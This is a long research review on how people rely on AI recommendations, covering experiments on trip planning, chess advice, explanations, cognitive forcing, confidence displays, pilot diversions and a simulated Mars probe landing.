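The extra reliance was partly appropriate. With four features, participants chose the right route 79% of the time, so they had good reason to trust their own judgement over an AI system that was right 67% of the time. With eight or twelve features, participants' final choices were less accurate than the AI system's, so they had reason to rely on it more. But participants with twelve features still underrelied on it, rejecting more than half of the recommendations that would have corrected a mistake. They also overrelied on it, giving up right answers of their own more often than participants with four features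 did.

Salimzadeh attributes the lower accuracy on complex trips to participants relying too much on the AI. The figures cannot establish this, because complex trips are harder to plan anyway and no group planned them without advice. Each participant also saw only one wrong recommendation, so the figures for resisting wrong advice are based on one trip per person.

The result also depends on the measure of reliance. When the trip was uncertain, people switched to the AI system's route more often, but their overall agreement with it (adherence) fell from 60% to 54%. They agreed with it less often to begin with, and the extra switching did not make up the difference. A researcher who measured only adherence would have concluded that uncertainty makes people rely on AI less.

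Trust, which participants rated on a questionnaire afterwards, did not differ significantly with complexity or uncertainty, although reliance did.

Uncertain information made people less accurate when tasks had four or eight features, but more accurate when they had twelve. On the uncertain tasks with twelve features, their accuracy came close to the AI system's. Salimzadeh suggests that people found these tasks too hard and left more of the work to the AI system. If so, this helped only because the system was still right two times in three.

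A spacecraft crew would usually discuss a decision like this. In another of Salimzadeh's experiments, 256 people planned trips in pairs with an AI system. Like individuals, pairs were less accurate when trips were complex or uncertain. But in every condition, their final choices were better than the ones they made before seeing the AI system's advice, and the improvement was particularly clear on complex trips. Salimzadeh thinks the pairs improved by combining the advice with their own judgement, since they did not simply agree with the AI system more. Pairs also spent longer discussing uncertain trips after seeing the advice, which could be a problem in an emergency.

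In one experiment that Salimzadeh cites, however, complexity made no significant difference to how well people did with AI help. Participants looked for a house that met either three or five conditions. The researchers thought that participants had learned the task as they went along. The difference between three and five conditions is also fairly small.

### Decisions that are hard for the AI system too

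In the picture and trip experiments, the AI system was as accurate on hard decisions as on easy ones, but real assistants are more accurate on some cases than on others. The data used to build a diagnostic system may include few examples of an unusual fault, which may also be new to the crew.

There is less evidence about how people respond in this situation. Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment by Chiang and Yin in which people relied more on an AI system when a case was unlike those in its training data, because they thought they did worse on such cases themselves. AI systems also tend to be less accurate on unfamiliar cases, so a crew facing a fault nobody has seen before might rely more on the assistant when it is less accurate.

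Radiologists reading chest X-rays made a different mistake. They generally gave the AI system's predictions too little weight, one of the researchers said in an interview with MIT IDE, a research centre on the digital economy. When the AI system was uncertain, however, its predictions made them less accurate than they were without AI help. They also treated its predictions as independent evidence, although these came from the same X-rays they were reading. A radiologist who suspects pneumonia from a faint shadow may become too confident when the AI system agrees, even though its prediction may rest on the same shadow. The oxygen example has the same problem of correlated errors.

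### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Older studies tested whether people treat advice differently because it comes from a machine. In *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), participants forecast outcomes such as how well business students would do on their course. Only some participants first saw how a statistical model performed, including its mistakes. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's forecasts or a human's, usually their own. Those who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it outperform the human forecaster.

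Logg and colleagues found the opposite tendency, which they called algorithm appreciation. They asked people to make estimates, such as someone's weight from a photograph, and gave them advice that supposedly came from either an algorithm or other people. The advice was the same in both cases, but people moved further towards it when they thought an algorithm had produced it. The preference was weaker when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. It was also weaker among professional forecasters, who were less accurate because they relied so little on the advice.

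The two findings are compatible. Dietvorst and colleagues mostly studied people who had seen an algorithm fail and then chose between it and their own judgment. Logg and colleagues mostly compared an algorithm with other advisers, without showing people its mistakes first. A support worker who has used an assistant for a month is in the same position as Dietvorst's participants, because they have seen it make mistakes and their alternative is usually to write the reply themselves.

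Zhang and colleagues cite work by Papenmeier and colleagues in which people thought an AI system was less accurate when it made errors on easy decisions than when it made them on hard ones. Suggesting a reply with the wrong opening hours could therefore hurt an assistant's reputation more than misdiagnosing an obscure software fault. Whether that is justified depends on the assistant, because an AI system can fail at tasks people find easy and still be good at tasks they find hard.

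In *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence*, Bogert, Schecter and Watson (2021) tested whether task difficulty affects the preference for algorithms. In three experiments with about 1,500 people in total, participants estimated how many people were in a photograph of a crowd, received advice and estimated again. The advice differed only in its label, which was either "an algorithm trained on 5000 images" or "the average guess of 5000 other ...".

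In the first experiment, each participant saw only one of the labels. The weight of advice was about 0.15 higher for hard photographs than for easy ones. The algorithm label added about 0.11, and roughly another 0.04 when the photograph was hard. If someone first estimates 200 people and the advice is 300, a hard photograph moves their final answer about 15 people closer to the advice. The extra preference for algorithms on hard photographs is real but small, moving the answer closer by about another four people.

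In the second experiment, each of the 514 participants saw both labels. The algorithm label made no significant difference on easy photographs, but people again gave advice with that label about 0.04 more weight on hard ones. Earlier studies had found either that difficulty did not affect algorithm appreciation or that people relied on algorithms less as tasks became harder. Bogert and colleagues argue that their experiments varied difficulty more strongly and precisely.

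In these two experiments, the advice was always correct, so participants would have done best to copy it every time. The results therefore show that people are more willing to accept advice on hard tasks, but not that they can tell when they should. In the third experiment, half of the advice was twice the true number. Participants noticed the bad advice to some extent, giving it about 0.11 less weight than good advice when it supposedly came from the crowd and more than 0.14 less when it supposedly came from the algorithm.

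More recent work suggests that labeling advice as coming from a machine matters less when people know how accurate their advisers are. In *Drivers and influence of social conformity on decision making in human-AI teams* (2026), participants received advice from both humans and AI systems, and the advice sometimes conflicted. Humans and AI systems had equal influence as sources of information. When all the advisers were equally reliable, human advice had some additional influence, apparently from social pressure, but this disappeared in a second study in which the advisers' accuracy varied. In both studies, participants gave the most weight to their own information.

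*Adapting to the algorithm* describes three experiments in which people judged whether a cloud of moving dots was drifting left or right. If they were unsure, they could consult an algorithm that they knew was right 70% of the time. People who could compare that figure with their own accuracy tended to ignore the algorithm when the task was easy and use it when the task was hard. They came much closer to the theory's recommendations than people in the biography experiment, who knew neither the AI system's accuracy nor their own. But judging the dots is a very simple task, and an assistant in a real job rarely has one accuracy figure that applies to every question.

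*AI Aversion or Appreciation?* (Qin et al., 2025) pooled 163 studies of how people respond to AI and to humans doing the same job. It concluded that people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than a human and do not think the decision needs to account for someone's individual circumstances. Otherwise they prefer a human. By this account, a crew member might welcome an AI diagnosis of a fault in an oxygen generator, while a support worker might reject an AI-suggested reply to a customer whose father has just died, even if the refund it offers is correct. Many of these studies measured attitudes, which are an imperfect guide to what people do, as the first section explained.

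### Chess moves and what follows them

All these experiments treat each decision as separate. In practice, customers usually write back after a reply, and a repair leaves the spacecraft in a new state that the crew has to manage. Poulidis, Ge and colleagues used chess to study how advice affects later decisions. Chess suits this because computers play it extremely well and researchers can measure the quality of every move.

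INSEAD Knowledge's *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do?* describes an experiment with about 300 players from 55 countries, including 36 with official master titles. In some games, an AI system showed players the best move at certain critical moments. In others, it told them the moment was critical but did not recommend a move. In the remaining games, players had no help.

Showing players the best move improved their play at that moment, but they made more mistakes and took longer to decide on the moves that followed. The alerts improved the immediate move by less, but players also did better on later moves. Both kinds of help led to better results than no help, so the later mistakes only partly offset the benefit of the recommendations.

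Poulidis and colleagues say the later decline happened because the recommendations interrupted players' thinking and reduced their effort. One player said, "I got lazy and just trusted the (action) signals without calculating." The researchers call the decline the "uncharted waters" effect, although that name suggests that players found themselves in positions they did not understand.

Unfamiliar positions could cause the same decline in a player who was trying hard. Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues, in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*, point out that the best move is best only if the player also finds the right moves afterwards. As an invented example, suppose a sacrifice would give a perfect player a 90% chance of winning, but a club player who does not see the point of it only 40%. A plainer move would give the perfect player 75% and the club player 60%. An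 AI system advising the club player should recommend the plainer move. Narayanan and colleagues propose choosing advice according to how well the particular person is likely to do after taking it.

The two explanations call for different remedies. If people stop thinking when they receive an answer, an alert that leaves the decision to them may be better. If they don't understand the position they reach by following the answer, the assistant should recommend something they can continue from on their own, or keep helping. Researchers could distinguish between the explanations by comparing players who reach the same position with and without a recommendation. If those who followed advice play worse from there, the position cannot be the whole reason.

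Both problems could arise outside chess. An assistant might correctly suggest that a customer edit a configuration file, but the support worker may be unable to answer the customer's next question about it. The fastest repair to an oxygen generator might leave the crew running it in a mode they have never practised. In either case, a slower solution that the worker or crew understands could lead to a better result.

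For expert players, an alert provided more than 70% of the benefit of seeing the best move. Weaker players gained less, presumably because knowing that a moment is critical helps little if they cannot find the right move. This difference fits the Theory of Technology Dominance, which predicts that experts and novices will get different results from the same system. It also makes it hard for a company with many new support workers to choose between alerts and explicit answers, because new workers most need the answers but may learn less from them than experienced workers do.

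### Pooled results

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, how well the AI system did alone and how well they did together. On average, people with AI help did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI help would outperform about 74% of people without it, and the average combination would outperform only about 41% of results from the better of the two alone.

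Whether AI help is a success therefore depends on whether the results are compared with those of people working alone or those of the AI working alone. A company that cannot let an AI system answer customers by itself may be content if its support workers do better with AI than they did before. If the company could automate the task, it has to consider that the support workers may be making the results worse than the AI's would be alone.

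The losses were in tasks where people made decisions, such as classifying an image or forecasting a number. Combinations did better in tasks where people created something, such as a piece of text. However, only about a tenth of the results came from such tasks, and the average gain was small enough to be due to chance. A support worker writing to a customer does both kinds of task, first deciding what is wrong and then explaining it. An assistant could help with the explanation without improving the diagnosis.

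Vaccaro and colleagues also found that people and AI systems together tended to do better than either alone when the people were better than the AI system, and worse than the AI system alone when it was better. The noisy pictures followed the same pattern. People were slightly better than the AI system on low-workload pictures and gained from its advice. On high-workload pictures they were much worse, and the combination did worse than the AI system alone. Difficulty may affect the result mainly by changing which of the two is more accurate. If an assistant improved while its users stayed the same, it would be better than them on more of their decisions. The experiments in this analysis are all from before mid-2023, so most used AI systems far weaker than current ones.

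### What short online tasks leave out

Most of these participants had little reason to care about the answer. In the biography experiment, they received £2 for taking part and one penny for each correct answer. In the trip experiment, they received 20 pence for a correct answer. By the reasoning in the previous section, it would make sense for them to accept a doubtful recommendation if checking it took any real effort. It would not make sense for a crew member deciding whether to shut down an oxygen generator, so the overreliance rates in these experiments are probably a poor estimate of the rates on a spacecraft.

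Participants also had few ways to check an answer. They could not look up the person in the biography, and staring at a noisy picture does not make it clearer. In hard laboratory decisions, the only evidence is often the person's own impression and the AI system's answer. Many hard decisions at work become easier when people take the time to gather more information. A support worker, for example, can open the customer's account, search the help pages or ask a colleague.

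A session of 16 or 25 minutes is also weak evidence of how people would use AI over months. *Using Imperfect AI to Support High-Stakes Decisions* (Zhang, 2025) describes an experiment in which 47 people judged 50 biographies with AI help. Some did them all in one sitting, and others did them in ten sets of five, with breaks of at least an hour to prevent tiredness and boredom. In both groups, people overrelied on the AI more and decided faster as they went on. A support worker who sees suggestions all day could become careless in the same way. However, support workers find out about some of the assistant's mistakes when customers complain, a chance to learn that people don't get in experiments without feedback.

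Few participants were experts, apart from the radiologists, the professional forecasters and the stronger chess players. This makes it hard to test the prediction that experienced people will use an assistant mainly for complex tasks. For example, participants paid to guess professions from biographies had no established way of doing so, and no reputation to lose if they guessed wrong.

Zhang also interviewed airline pilots, whose work is closer to an astronaut's. They said they would not trust an AI system blindly, but they also did not want to judge whether each recommendation was correct, because this would add to their work when they were already busy. Most laboratory experiments ask participants to judge each recommendation and give them nothing else to do. A pilot choosing where to land after a fault already has to gather information about the weather and nearby airports, so a recommendation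 that arrives before this work is done is one more thing to examine.

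## Experiments on how advice is presented

The timing of a recommendation can matter as much as its accuracy to a busy pilot or support worker. A recommendation can appear before or after a person has thought about the problem, with or without reasons, and with or without a sign of how likely it is to be right. Researchers have tested whether changing one of these features helps people use the same advice better.

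A new display can reduce overreliance just by making people follow less advice overall. To find out whether it also helps people tell right advice from wrong, researchers need to measure how often people follow each. Suppose support workers follow 80% of an assistant's right suggestions and 60% of its wrong ones. If an on-screen warning lowers these figures to 70% and 50%, the workers are more cautious but no better at spotting mistakes, because the gap is still 20 points. In yes-or-no decisions with an assistant that is right 75% of the time, they would get five fewer answers right in every hundred. If the warning instead changed the figures to 80% and 40%, the gap would double to 40 points.

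### Explanations

The most common addition to a recommendation is a reason for it, which is meant to help people notice and reject badly reasoned advice.

Mishra and colleagues asked 240 people to judge whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable. Everyone saw the photographs, the specifications and an AI system's overall verdict, which was right for 75% of the cars. One group saw nothing else. A second group also saw a short written explanation. A third saw two more verdicts, one based only on the photographs and one only on the specifications. The fourth saw all three verdicts with explanations.

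| What people saw | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict | 68% | 56% | 62% |
| Overall and separate verdicts | 72% | 64% | 63% |
| Overall verdict, explained | 72% | 60% | 64% |
| Overall and separate verdicts, explained | 77% | 65% | 67% |

Explanations raised the accuracy of decisions by about three percentage points on average, mainly because people followed more advice and most of it was right. The gap between how often people followed right advice and how often they followed wrong advice grew from about 10 to 12 points, which could easily be chance. All four groups would have done better by always following the AI system's advice.

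When the two verdicts agreed, showing them separately also made people follow more advice, both right and wrong. It did not change their decisions when the verdicts disagreed. People seemed to take agreement as proof that the advice was right, although the researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI system was right equally often whether the verdicts agreed or not. Agreement might be a useful sign in a real system, and participants had no way of knowing that it wasn't in this experiment.

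These results fit the earlier research that Mishra and colleagues cite, including a meta-analysis in which AI advice improved performance but adding explanations did not improve it further. One likely reason is that a language model can write an equally fluent explanation for a wrong answer. Vasconcelos and colleagues reduced overreliance with explanations that made an answer easier to check, but *Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang, Feger and colleagues, 2024) cites doubts about how often real tasks allow this. In customer support, a link to the relevant charge on the customer's account might make an answer easier to check, while a paragraph about why refunds usually take three days would only give the support worker more to read.

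### Asking for a judgement first, or imposing a delay

Another approach, called cognitive forcing, is to make people think before they can accept the advice. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" interrupt hasty decisions.

In the best-known experiment, from *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), 199 people looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace, and with what, to reduce the carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. In some designs, its recommendation and explanation appeared immediately. In others, people saw the advice only after making their own choice, waiting 30 seconds, or clicking to see it.

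When the AI system picked the wrong ingredient, people agreed with it 64% of the time if the advice appeared immediately and 48% of the time with cognitive forcing. Cognitive forcing also raised the share who found the right ingredient despite the wrong advice from 8% to 27%. That was still well below the 49% reached on the same questions by people without any AI help.

Across all questions, people chose the right ingredient 57% of the time with cognitive forcing and 56% without it. Judging from these averages, accuracy fell from about 72% to 67% when the AI system was right. People therefore followed less good advice with cognitive forcing, but their use of bad advice fell more, which suggests that they became somewhat better at telling the two apart. Part of the difference may arise because someone who ignores correct advice can still reach the right answer alone. In the re-arrest experiment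 that Guo and colleagues reanalysed, having people answer before seeing the advice brought no such improvement.

Cognitive forcing takes time and annoys users. Participants rated the system as more complex with cognitive forcing, 2.95 out of 5 compared with 2.64. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* describes the trade-off as better decisions for less usability, which overstates the benefit in the meal experiment, where decisions improved only when the AI system was wrong. A 30-second wait before each of 100 suggested replies would add 50 minutes to a support worker's day, but a crew deciding whether to shut down an oxygen generator can usually spare 30 seconds.

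### Showing confidence or a range

A confidence figure can help people choose which advice to follow if the figure is accurate. An AI system is well calibrated if, for example, 80% of the answers it marks as 80% certain are right.

Suppose an assistant suggests replies in 100 chats. It marks 50 as 90% certain and 50 as 60% certain, and both figures are accurate, so 75 suggestions are right. A support worker who would get 70% of either group right without help can follow the first 50 suggestions and answer the other 50 chats alone, getting 45 + 35 = 80 right. Without the figures, the worker would have to find the weak suggestions by reading them. The figures would not help if the assistant marked every suggestion as 90% certain.

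Zhang and colleagues report that confidence figures have helped people rely on AI advice more appropriately in several experiments, and they consider these figures more promising than explanations. But good calibration is hard to achieve, and AI systems can be wrong with high confidence.

When advice includes a number, the display can show a range. Chen, Sadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Missing Pieces*, studied this outside the laboratory with 51 drivers who worked through platforms such as Uber and DoorDash. For up to seven working days, the drivers used a tool that recommended when to drive and estimated the earnings. One group saw a single estimate for the week, and another saw an estimate for each day. A third saw an average with a pessimistic and an optimistic figure, taken from the 10th and 90th percentiles of past earnings. The fourth saw the same range with more cautious wording,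 describing what "a driver following this schedule" would earn on average instead of what "you" would earn.

Drivers who saw ranges started with more trust than those who saw one weekly figure, 4.18 out of 5 compared with 3.34. The researchers had expected ranges to reduce trust by making possible errors visible. The advantage disappeared with the cautious wording, and later in the study there was no significant difference even without that wording.

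Daily estimates, and ranges with cautious wording, raised the reliance score from 0.32 to about 0.59, although drivers in these groups did not trust the tool more. The score counted drivers as relying on the tool if they planned to use it at least as much the next day and then completed that day's survey. It therefore shows which displays kept drivers using the tool, but does not measure whether they could tell a good schedule from a bad one. Only 33 of the 51 drivers completed all seven days.

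Ranges also cause misunderstandings. Of the four interviewed drivers who had seen one, three at least sometimes paid more attention to the optimistic figure than to the average. One of them lost trust in the tool partly because the pessimistic figure seemed too low to be possible. A crew member who reads that the oxygen will last between 150 and 260 hours could make the same mistakes, with more serious consequences.

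### Adjusting the display to the person's trust

The displays described so far are the same for every user, but someone who trusts an assistant too little needs different help from someone who trusts it too much. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) asked people to rate their trust in an AI system from 0 to 10 after every decision. Laypeople answered science questions and doctors diagnosed patients from written symptoms. Each person gave an answer, saw the AI system's answer and confidence, decided again and then learned the correct answer.

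In cases where the doctor and the AI system initially disagreed, doctors accepted 26% of the system's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% when it was higher.

The researchers then changed the display according to each person's last trust rating. If the rating was below 5, the person saw an explanation supporting the AI system's answer. If it was above 8, they saw reasons why the answer might be wrong. In a test with a real language model and 30 people in each group, the share of right answers that people rejected at low trust fell from 65% to 44%. The share of wrong answers they accepted at high trust fell from 56% to 42%. Across these moments of low and high trust, accuracy rose from 58% to 68%, and the difference between the share of right advice people followed and the share of wrong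 advice they followed grew from about 17 to 32 percentage points.

This is better evidence of improved judgement than the car experiment provides. In the controlled experiments with a simulated AI system, the combined rate of both kinds of error also fell when trust was low and when it was high, so the displays did more than make people follow the advice more or less often. Always showing a supporting explanation worked less well and made the doctors less accurate.

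The explanations may not account for all of the effect. People who saw a supporting explanation had to wait 15 seconds before making a final decision, and in another experiment a 10-second pause when trust was high reduced overreliance without any explanation. A 10-second message reading "AI is thinking", shown before the advice when trust was low, did not help. The comparisons also cover particular moments rather than whole sessions, and an intervention can affect who reaches a moment of low or high trust.

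The method would be hard to use at work, since few support workers would rate their trust after every chat. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to estimate trust from session records, such as how often the AI system had recently been right, but none of their methods could reliably detect when trust was low or high. Participants also learned the right answer immediately, whereas a support worker may learn it much later or not at all.

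Srinivasan and Thomason acknowledge that an assistant could easily become manipulative if it chooses its arguments according to the user's mood. An experienced crew member might reasonably prefer to see the arguments on both sides every time. Srinivasan and Thomason also point out that high trust may be justified when the AI system is much more accurate than the person.

### Choosing when to give advice

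Software can also decide whether to offer advice at all. In *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024), participants chose which of two sets of exercises better suited a fictional person, such as a 31-year-old cook who wanted to lose weight and become more flexible. They could get no help, an explanation alone, a recommendation with an explanation, or a recommendation with an explanation only if they asked for it.

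The researchers first gave 142 people different kinds of help at random. They then used reinforcement learning, in which software learns which actions lead to the best results, to choose the kind of help to give each person on each question. The choice depended on how much the person knew and on their "need for cognition", or how much they enjoy effortful thinking.

In two further experiments, with 316 and 964 people, participants who received help chosen to maximise accuracy did better than those who always saw a recommendation and an explanation. In the first, people with a high need for cognition were right 75% of the time, compared with 71% for the AI system and 59% for people alone. In the second, people with a low need for cognition were right 77% of the time, compared with 73% for the AI system. Both results are examples of complementarity, in which people with AI help do better than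 either people or the AI system alone.

The main weakness of the experiments is that the software's input included whether each recommendation was right. It improved accuracy largely by withholding the wrong ones. Harvard SEAS, the university's engineering school, describes this input as the AI model's confidence, but it came from the answer key, a simplification that Buçinca and colleagues themselves call unrealistic. There were only two options, so a system with this information could replace each wrong recommendation with the other option and be right every time. Beating an AI system that was right 71% of the time is therefore weak evidence of complementarity.

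The software had removed much of the wrong advice, so participants did not have to become better at telling right advice from wrong. A real assistant would have to use its own confidence to decide which advice to remove, so the method would work only as well as that confidence was calibrated.

The researchers also tried choosing help that would teach people more about exercise. In the first experiment, people with a low need for cognition learned more from this help than from help chosen for accuracy, but the second, larger experiment found no such difference. People in the same group who saw explanations without recommendations learned more than people who also saw the recommendations, but they overrelied more, so more thought does not always protect people from a misleading explanation.

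When advice was available on request, people with a low need for cognition asked for it only 21% of the time, compared with 52% for the others, so for many people optional advice was much the same as no advice. In *Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies*, Bhatt, Chen and colleagues present a method that uses a person's earlier decisions to choose which form of support to give them. Srinivasan and Thomason object that this method assumes people will keep responding to a display in the same way, although their trust changes as they use it.

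### Supporting the person's own reasoning

A recommendation encourages people to start with an answer and look for reasons to accept or reject it. An alternative is to help them while they gather information and compare options. Zhang and colleagues tested this with 32 professional airline pilots in a flight simulator. Each pilot flew three flights and had to choose another airport when something went wrong.

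Every version of the software had a table of nearby airports, with details such as weather and remaining fuel. One version also recommended up to three airports once an emergency began. Another offered continuous support, including during normal flight, by highlighting possible problems such as a wet runway, but it never recommended an airport. A third combined the two, and a fourth had only the table.

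On the last flight, a power cut closed Hamburg airport and the software recommended Hanover, without accounting for other aircraft that would also divert there and fill the airport. The researchers counted pilots as overrelying if they chose Hanover without considering the traffic, and used the same measure for pilots who saw no recommendation.

| Version (eight pilots each) | Chose Hanover without considering traffic | Time saved after an engine failure on the first flight |
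|---|---|---|
| Plain table | 1 | – |
| Recommendations | 6 | 85 seconds |
| Continuous support | 4 | 99 seconds |
| Both | 3 | 119 seconds |

The time savings over the plain table were statistically significant for continuous support and the combined version, but significant only by a looser standard for recommendations alone. In the choice of Hanover, the only significant difference was between recommendations alone and the plain table. If recommendations alone and the combined version were equally risky, a difference as large as six against three would still occur by chance about one time in six. The experiment therefore gives good reason to worry about recommendations, but only weak evidence that continuous support solves the problem.

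The study also cannot show whether continuous support helped pilots tell right advice from wrong. On the first two flights, nearly all the pilots, including those who saw no recommendation, chose the recommended airport, so there was almost no underreliance to measure. The highlights also caused errors. Berlin was a good alternative to Hanover, but the software marked its slightly wet runway in red. Pilots who knew the runway was safe still found the colour hard to ignore.

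Continuous support worked best when pilots had prepared for the kind of emergency they faced. On the second flight, a passenger had a heart attack over the sea, and several pilots had already worked out where they would go. After the engine failure, pilots spent several minutes securing the engine while the aircraft flew on, so their plans were partly out of date.

Language models can comment directly on a person's reasoning. In *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (Reicherts, Liu and colleagues, 2025), 21 people adjusted an investment portfolio with two assistants. One recommended funds to buy. The other prompted people to write down what they planned to do and why, then inserted comments into their text. The comments led to slightly better results and fitted more easily into people's thinking, but the recommendations took less effort to use and gave people more new ideas. Participants were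 evenly split on which assistant they preferred. The experiment did not measure overreliance, and investment choices rarely have one right answer. A support worker could use the commenting assistant to check a planned diagnosis before replying, though few would have time to write out their reasoning in every chat.

As a compromise, some pilots suggested that the software mark the suitable airports and leave the choice to them. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI* (2025) reports a large test of a similar idea, in which an AI system limited the actions available to players in a game about containing wildfires. The 1,600 participants played 16,000 games, and those with this help did about 30% better than people playing alone and over 2% better than the AI system alone. This is stronger evidence of complementarity than the exercise experiments provide, because the AI system did not have an answer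 key. Such a system may leave out the right option, so a crew would need a way to see what it had excluded.

### The case for recommendations

Of the 32 pilots, 17 either found recommendations helpful or asked for them, while 11 rejected them or found them unhelpful. Recommendations quickly draw attention to good options, including unfamiliar ones that a tired or hurried person might miss. This speed matters in an emergency, when, as one pilot said, "you only have fuel for half an hour".

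The recommendations were most useful to pilots who already had a plan. In the heart-attack scenario, pilots with both kinds of support decided 82 seconds faster than those with recommendations alone, though the difference just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Many of the pilots with both had already chosen Casablanca in case of an urgent problem, and the recommendation confirmed their choice. Pilots who saw only the recommendation had to check it first. However, confirmation saves time only if the recommendation is right, and a pilot who had planned to land at Hanover would have been reassured in the same way.

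Rejecting advice can also lead to mistakes and delays. In the car experiment, people rejected about 30% of the recommendations, and two-thirds of the rejected ones were right. This matters more when the assistant is more accurate. For example, if 98 of 100 suggested replies to password questions are right, a new display might help support workers catch both wrong replies but lead them to reject three right ones. Customers could then get more wrong answers than before, and the work would take longer.

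## Simulated spacecraft landings with an AI adviser

Knowing the situation may help people tell right advice from wrong. In Zhang and colleagues' flight simulator, for example, only pilots who considered the traffic could see what was wrong with the recommendation to land at Hanover.

*Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh, 2023) tested whether people use advice better if they first see the conditions it depends on. In two experiments, participants decided whether to land a probe on Mars, first with an AI adviser that was always right and then with one that was often wrong. *Aligning Judgment Using Task Context and Explanations to Improve Human-Recommender System Performance* (Srivastava and Feigh, 2024) compared this background information, called context, with a one-sentence explanation of the advice.

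### One landing decision

The participant plays the commander of a spacecraft orbiting Mars who has to land a probe with help from an "AI Mission Computer". With context, each trial has six steps.

1. Three screens show the positions of the navigation satellites, the dust storms on the planet and the angle at which the probe would enter the atmosphere.
2. The participant judges whether these conditions are safe enough to attempt a landing, then sees the Mission Computer's judgement of the same conditions.
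3. The Mission Computer presents a landing trajectory with six charts. They show the probe's speed at each altitude, its rate of heating, its total heat load, its acceleration, its path over the ground and the confidence in the landing. Shading marks safe, risky and dangerous values.
4. The participant decides whether to execute the landing or abort it.
5. The Mission Computer gives its own verdict, which agrees or disagrees with the participant's.
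6. The participant makes a final decision.

The conditions are simple enough for a beginner to understand. In slides for *Improving Human Situation Awareness in AI-Advised Decision Making*, Srivastava and Feigh (2022) label coverage by two satellites "bad", three "okay" and five "great", and they sort the weather into four levels of risk.

In the 2024 comparison, only some participants saw an explanation with the verdict in step 5. One explanation said that the heating looked risky and that the acceleration and landing figures looked "particularly bad".

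All participants had to commit to a decision before seeing the advice. This is itself a form of cognitive forcing and may have reduced overreliance in every group.

### Participants and groups

Srivastava and colleagues recruited 90 adults in the United States for each of the first two experiments through the online platform Prolific. Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh (2022) reported, in a paper with the same title as the slides, that the first experiment had 70 women and 20 men, aged 18 to 65. Participants didn't need spaceflight experience. They watched training videos and completed six practice landings. Only those who did well enough went on to ten real trials, so the results leave out the people who found the task hardest.

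A third of the participants saw no context and began with the trajectory in step 3. Another third saw the three screens, and the rest saw the screens and answered a question about each one, such as which satellite was closest to Mars. Half the participants in each third also had to mark every trajectory chart as "Good", "Bad" or "Maybe". This made six groups of 15 people.

The researchers scripted the Mission Computer's responses. Its verdict on the landing was right in all ten trials of the first experiment and in 60% of trials in the second, where it made mistakes in particular weather conditions that the researchers did not reveal. They chose 60% because earlier research suggested that automation starts to harm people's performance when its reliability falls below about 70%. The Mission Computer's assessment of the conditions in step 2 was always right in both experiments.

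### Results with each adviser

| | Adviser always right | Adviser right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| First decision matched the adviser's, without context | 60–85% of trials | 60–75% of trials |
| First decision matched the adviser's, with context | 80–95% of trials | 55–70% of trials |
| Final decisions | About 90% matched the adviser's, with or without context | With context, more agreement with right advice and less with wrong advice |
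| Mental demand and effort | Higher with context | Higher with context |
| Frustration | Lower with context | No significant change |
| Trust in the adviser's abilities | Little change with context | Slightly lower with context, not significant |

In the first experiment, the adviser's verdict was always correct. Context clearly improved people's first decisions, which they made before seeing the verdict, but did not significantly improve their final ones. People without context made more mistakes at first but corrected many of them after seeing the verdict, and ended up about as accurate as people with context.

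The 2022 paper calls this readiness to switch overreliance, but by this report's definition it was correct reliance, because the advice was never wrong. If anything, the participants underrelied, since their final decisions still differed from the adviser's in about one trial in ten. But people who could not see the conditions might have switched just as readily to bad advice, so the second experiment matters more.

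When the adviser was unreliable, people who had context accepted less of its wrong advice (p = 0.0006). Their agreement with wrong advice fell towards 40%, while their agreement with correct advice rose towards 100%. Context made no significant difference to overall agreement, but overall agreement is a poor measure here because the two changes partly cancel out.

Srivastava and colleagues treat 60% as the ideal rate of overall agreement because the adviser was right 60% of the time. But someone who agreed in a random 60% of trials would, on average, get only 52% of decisions right.

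The average accuracy figures from the 2024 paper allow a better estimate of how well people separated good advice from bad. With context, people made the right final decision in about eight of ten trials. The adviser was wrong in four of those ten. If people accepted 40% of the wrong advice, they were right in 2.4 of those four trials. They would then have been right in about 5.6 of the other six, so they would have followed about 93% of the right advice. That is about 53 percentage points higher than the rate at which they accepted wrong advice.

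Without context, people were right in about seven trials. If they followed 85% of the right advice, they must also have followed a little over half of the wrong advice, a gap of about 32 percentage points between the two rates. The 85% is a guess, because the papers show most of these averages only in charts, but any figure between 80% and 93% gives a gap of roughly 30 points. Context therefore seems to have made people better at choosing which advice to follow, as well as more cautious.

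This is stronger evidence about resisting bad advice than the trip-planning experiment could provide, because each participant received four wrong recommendations instead of one. People with context were also much more accurate than the adviser, which alone would have been right in only six trials. But it isn't clear that the adviser made them more accurate, because the papers do not report how often first decisions were correct with the unreliable adviser. Its advice may have contributed little to the 80%.

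### More work for the participant

In both experiments, people who had context reported more mental demand and effort on NASA's Task Load Index. With the reliable adviser, they also reported less frustration and rated their own performance higher. Neither rating changed significantly with the unreliable adviser, although Srivastava and colleagues conclude that context raised people's confidence in their own performance in both experiments.

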